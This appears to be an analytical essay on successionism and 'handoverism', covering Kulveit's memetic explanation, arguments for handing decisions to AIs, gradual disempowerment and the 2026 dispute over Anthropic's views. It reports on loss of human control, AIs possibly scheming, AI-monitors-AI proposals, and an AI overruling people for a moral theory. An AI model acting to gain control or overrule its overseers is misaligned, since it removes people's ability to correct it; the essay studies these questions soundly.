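People often find an idea attractive before they have examined the arguments for it. If many of the people drawn to successionism build AI, its appeal may matter as much as the arguments. Jan Kulveit's 2025 essay on the memetics of successionism gives the most detailed account of this appeal. In memetics, ideas are things people copy from one another, so the ideas that spread are those people most want to repeat, whether or not they are true.

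### Kulveit's five tensions

Kulveit starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and corrects itself when it is wrong. Two clashing beliefs produce a similar kind of error, which people feel as the discomfort psychologists call cognitive dissonance. An idea that removes the clash brings relief, so people adopt it and pass it on. Kulveit expects that when a large group shares the same discomfort, someone will eventually come up with a story that relieves it.

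He finds five tensions of this kind around AI, and successionism offers relief from each of them:

| The tension | The relief |
|---|---|
| Builders want to be the heroes of their own story, but many think their work could kill everyone | They are helping to create the next stage of life |
| It is sad to imagine humans becoming obsolete | Our successors will carry on what matters about us |
| It is hard to see why we would stay in control of much more powerful minds | Losing control is no disaster if those minds deserve to have it |
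| People once denied moral concern to other groups, and we may be doing the same to AIs | Welcoming AIs puts us on the right side of history |
| Technology has mostly improved life, but this technology may end it | AI is progress after all, and only our self-regard made it look like a threat |

The tension is probably sharpest for people who build AI. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone can leave the field, convince himself that the risk is lower, or keep both his job and his estimate by deciding that the outcome would not be so bad.

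According to Kulveit, successionists mostly recombine older ideas, such as a low opinion of humanity, the belief that history has a direction, and the hope that moral concern will keep widening. He doubts that any one of these explains the view's spread, because misanthropy puts most people off, many ideologies claim to know where history is going, and few people yet feel moral concern for AIs. He thinks the combination spreads because it relieves many tensions at once.

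Kulveit also suspects that chatbots help spread the view. Personas that win users' money and affection tend to multiply. They seldom call for humanity's replacement, but they talk about partnership between humans and AI and about cosmic evolution. He says the overall effect is unclear.

Elon Musk's posts fit this account quite well. In 2014 he called humanity's role as a bootloader unfortunate, and in 2026, after founding an AI company, he called it a success. Hans Moravec fits the account badly, because he was already cheerful about our replacement in 1988, when hardly anyone in his field worried about extinction and there was little discomfort to relieve. One reader of Kulveit's essay similarly suggested that most of today's successionists never feel the fear or sadness it describes, because they assume from the start that new technology is good.

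### San Francisco and science fiction

The critic who told the parable of the plastic forest traces the view to the culture of San Francisco and thinks some of its origins are admirable. People there took AI seriously while most of the world ignored it, and they belong to a tradition of widening moral concern that also supported women's rights and animal welfare.

He is more critical of three intellectual habits. The first is trusting a process over anyone's judgement. Someone who has seen markets and evolution outdo human planners may come to feel that whatever wins a competition between minds ought to win. The second is the reverence for mathematics that motivates the search for a single measure of value. The third is moral abstraction, the belief that real value can't have much to do with anything as parochial as a species descended from apes.

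These habits are common in San Francisco, but just as common among the people there who most fear AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky reveres mathematics and reasons about value abstractly, but he wants AI development to stop. So the culture may explain why people there argue about humanity's replacement, but not why some of them welcome it.

Jaron Lanier has guessed that science-fiction villains contribute to the view's spread. Films often make their killer machines stylish and powerful, and a teenager might admire them more than the humans they hunt. But millions of people enjoyed the same films and still sided with the humans.

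### The same story about doomers

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected that Kulveit explained his opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He pointed out that someone could write the same kind of essay about AI safety, and worried that such essays would turn the dispute between the safety community and accelerationists into a propaganda war.

The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people enjoy believing in AI doom because it makes them feel they know an enormously important secret. A reader who shares Kulveit's worries wondered whether it might even be comfortable to think doom very likely. More bad news hardly hurts someone who already expects the worst, and nobody can blame them for failing to prevent something almost certain.

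Kulveit accepted part of this. He said he had similar concerns about the ideas surrounding doom and should have used several examples. He had used one because readers find memetics hard to follow in the abstract. He thought any example would have annoyed someone, because explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it.

Kulveit still doubts that many people reach successionism by careful reasoning. He argues that questions about what is valuable and what the far future holds are so difficult that a clever person can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any answer, and that people then choose the answer that suits what they already believe. He adds that hardly any philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses. But the philosopher Derek Shiller has defended humanity's extinction with explicit premises, and describing the mood of AI engineers does not refute those premises.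 If these questions are as hard as Kulveit says, his opponents could also cite that difficulty against his own confidence that they are wrong.

The origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he discovered the ring shape of benzene in a daydream about a snake biting its tail, but the dream was not evidence for or against the ring. An explanation like Kulveit's can show only that successionism's popularity among AI builders is weak evidence for it, since they would find it appealing even if it were false.

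Nobody seems to have tested any of these explanations. To test Kulveit's, researchers could ask people with job offers from AI companies how bad human replacement would be, and ask them again two years later. If he is right, those who took the jobs should have grown more relaxed about it than those who turned them down, especially if they still thought the danger was high.

### Handing over control

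By late 2026 the AI industry was mostly arguing about a milder view. Parekh (2026) describes in his newsletter how Scott Alexander distinguished "successionists" from "handoverists" in an October essay, "Against Against Handover". Successionists think AI should rule the Earth even if it tramples on human interests, and Alexander says almost everyone in AI safety opposes them. Handoverists put human interests first but think aligned AIs in control might serve those interests best, which Alexander finds plausible.

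He describes five versions of a handover, the last of which is called "God". If people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He asks why we should not tell it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

A handoverist resembles a patient who gives a surgeon control for an hour because he wants to live, not because he wants the surgeon to have his body. But the patient wakes up afterwards and can find another doctor, while a handover to a superintelligence might be permanent.

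Teslo's essay of 11 November turned this into a public controversy. She doubts that we could ever establish that an AI was benevolent enough to rule, and she asks what democracy would mean afterwards and when most of humanity would get to agree. She found few concrete descriptions of how a handover would work. The most detailed is *AI 2040*, a proposal by several prominent members of the AI safety community. Five days after the essay, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley wrote on X that everyone thinking about AI should learn the word "handoverism".

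Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of the view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at those companies. Parekh reports that the estimate comes from conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco. It includes people who are merely resigned to a handover as well as those who welcome one, so it does not measure how many successionists there are. She has also said that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop by themselves.

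### The case for letting AIs decide

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), is one of the fullest arguments for a handover. It was a personal guest post in Forethought's newsletter, so it doesn't commit the organisation to its view. The post gives three reasons to let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. Designers could make AIs more compassionate and honourable than evolution made us, AIs will be far more intelligent than we are, and during very rapid change some decisions may be needed faster than any human could make them.

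The blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI models are already nicer and more reflective than people. Claude is not coherent enough to be president, but if it were, the blogger would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. Claude's conversation is poor evidence that it would decide well in office, because companies train chatbots to give reasonable answers, and a president also has to act when enemies are lying and a mistake could start a war.

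Bentham's Bulldog does not want a handover yet. We would first need strong evidence that the AIs were not secretly scheming. They would also have to be good at philosophy, have stable preferences, and be willing to revise their values in response to better arguments. Before they took over most decisions, they would need to be immensely more intelligent than us and to have done well at something with lower stakes, such as running a company. For a while they would only advise the people in charge.

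The argument also depends on some guesses about value. The blogger guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of an ideal world, and that an unguided world, more like the present one, would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. The future we get without a handover would then be worth less than

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

of the best one. If a successful handover were worth 1, a failed one 0 and no handover 0.01, we should attempt it with any chance of success above 1%. But a superintelligence with the wrong values could do a great deal of harm. If a failed handover were as bad as a successful one would be good, we would need a chance of success above 50.5%. The case for patience therefore depends on how badly a handover could go, which is much harder to estimate than how well.

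Bentham's Bulldog answers the fear that people would lose their say by arguing that representative democracy is already a kind of handover, since voters let politicians decide for them. But voters can dismiss politicians. One route the essay recommends is to give digital minds political rights. These minds would eventually be numerous enough to make nearly every decision, and humans could never vote them out.

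This goes further than Alexander's definition, in which people hand over control for the sake of humanity. Bentham's Bulldog gives equal weight to digital minds, which might outnumber us by billions to one. This reasoning does not require anyone to welcome our replacement, but it makes our survival depend on whether the AIs keep to the compromise that leaves nearby space to humans.

### From handover to replacement

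Humanity could also lose control without ever deciding to hand it over. Kulveit and several colleagues called this gradual disempowerment in 2025. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that incentives could cause the economy, culture and governments to each drift away from what people want, until humans were "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

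The process would probably begin with work. Companies treat people tolerably well partly because they need workers and customers, and governments listen to citizens partly because they need taxes and soldiers. If AIs did the work and fought the wars, and their owners paid the taxes, much of that incentive would disappear. A company that kept humans in charge would be slower than its rivals, and a country that protected such companies would fall behind others. Culture might change too, as people spent more time with AI companions and read more AI writing. Each change would make the others harder to resist, and none would require an AI that wants power.

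Small steps add up quickly. Suppose that every year people hand over 10% of the decisions they still make. After 20 years they would be making

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

of the decisions they started with, though no single year would have looked like a handover.

Some decisions matter more than others, however. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A passenger in a driverless car gives up the steering but still chooses the destination, so she can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. Humanity could likewise delegate nearly all its decisions and still be in control if it could change its goals and take the decisions back. The danger in gradual disempowerment is that humanity might lose those powers too.

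An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" has described a similar pressure on organisations. He wrote that opposing a handover is easy in principle, but that organisations end up hastening it whatever their original goals, because those that embrace AI succeed.

Kulveit and his colleagues proposed measuring how much influence people are losing, preventing AIs from gaining too much, and strengthening human influence. Many handoverists could support all of this until they were satisfied that an AI was ready. But Kulveit fears that a civilisation that no longer needs people will eventually stop providing for them, while handoverists trust an aligned AI to provide for people after a handover because it cares about them. If the AI's values changed, or if it had only seemed to care, a handover that people made for their own benefit could end in the outcome that successionists accept, and people could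 no longer prevent it.

### The argument over Anthropic

On 25 November 2026, a week after Anthropic went public, Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Unnamed sources told Mills that a common view inside the company was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions described a consensus among some employees that humanity will hand authority to such systems, and in many cases should, if it can do so safely.

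None of the sources claimed that Anthropic's staff want humanity to disappear. "Some" decision-making power could mean anything from letting an AI drive a car to letting it run a country. Mills reports that supporters reason from driverless cars. Once statistics show that these cars are safer, they argue, it makes sense for people to drive much less, and they think the same will be true of other decisions. The comparison works best where everyone agrees on the aim and can count the failures, as with road deaths. Nobody can count the failures of a foreign policy in the same way, because people disagree about what it should achieve.

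The report also quoted several things that Dario Amodei had said over the years:

- He told the New York Times in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" we will want to turn decisions over to AI.
- In 2024 he expected AIs to lead scientific research projects one day and give orders to humans.
- In an essay from the same year, he described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps using a standard derived from human values.
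- He has also said that there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they decide less well.

An Anthropic slide that came out in litigation described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is several years old and we don't know who approved it, so it shows how someone at Anthropic was thinking then but doesn't establish what the company believes now.

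Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes handing over government to AI but has mixed views on automating particular tasks, which he regards as a separate question. He said that an AI that designs a cancer drug or writes software from start to finish could save many lives, but that some uses, including building more powerful AI, may need limits. He compared rule by AI to autocracy. Autocrats have always promised quicker and better decisions than democracies make, and he thinks we should refuse the offer even if the promise is true.

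The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. His distinction is consistent with some of them, since a medical AI doesn't govern anyone. It is harder to reconcile with the essay about the economy, because deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do, though he presented that as only one possibility.

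Williams (2026) rejects the denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, arguing that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other leaders of Anthropic have been much more explicit. Parekh reports that one of them, the co-founder Tom Brown, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff", though this is only a forecast. Parekh calls Amodei's position ambiguous. He notes that Amodei once named the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, in which benevolent AIs run a rich and peaceful civilisation, as the closest picture of a good future.

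Amodei's colleague Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has also rejected handoverism, so the reported consensus does not include everyone who works on alignment there.

All the public statements came from people with something to gain. Williams says a handover is extremely unpopular with the public, which gives any executive a reason to deny wanting one, particularly a week after selling shares. Rivals could also gain by associating Anthropic with a handover. Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote his post against a "handover" just after an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Amodei accused such rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

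### Do companies have another plan?

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus". He told Mills that it is extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who holds it is pleased about it. A prominent blogger on AI safety thinks that companies have drifted into it because they have nothing better to offer. He thinks their leaders know that people don't want a handover, but talk vaguely about democracy and hope that wiser AIs will help them work something out. He knows of only one plan that avoids a handover and isn't at least as bad, which is not building superintelligence.

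Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, comes closest to offering an alternative. He wants people to stay in control by using AIs to monitor other AIs. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. But Barak says that on our present course we will fail to do this and quickly lose control. His proposal would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. The blogger's claim therefore seems roughly right about finished plans, but the lack of a finished plan doesn't show that the companies want a handover.

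Companies' actions are easier to check than their staff's beliefs, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic told Mills that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, which is the opposite of what an unconditional successionist would do. In November it also said it did not expect that Claude could safely build one new model after another without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Yet The Straits Times reports that, by Anthropic's account, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company added in September and is speeding up work on its successor. Leading companies paused some of their work in 2026 for safety reasons, but none has stopped trying to build more powerful AI.

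None of this behaviour requires anyone to believe in successionism or handoverism. A company whose staff all dreaded a handover would still want its programmers to use AI to keep up with rivals that did. OpenAI and Meta are competing in the same way, though their leaders speak against a handover. Competition explains most of what companies have done so far, and there is no public evidence that any of them has made a decision because its leaders would accept humanity's replacement.

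Beliefs could matter more when a company has a choice. If human reviewers caught few errors in an AI's research and slowed it down by a third, a manager who thinks people must stay in charge would keep the reviewers, while one who expects to hand over control anyway might see little point in them. Companies also have room for judgement when they write the documents meant to shape their models' character. Bentham's Bulldog wants these documents to commit an AI to following the true moral theory, if there is one, and approves of Anthropic's wording. Such a commitment could make an AI wiser, but it could also give the AI a reason to overrule people who disagreed with it, unless its makers put human oversight first.

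Outsiders can't see most of these choices. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants governments to require AI companies to report how much of their AI development they have automated. Such reports would show whether people still made the important decisions, but they would not reveal what anyone believes.
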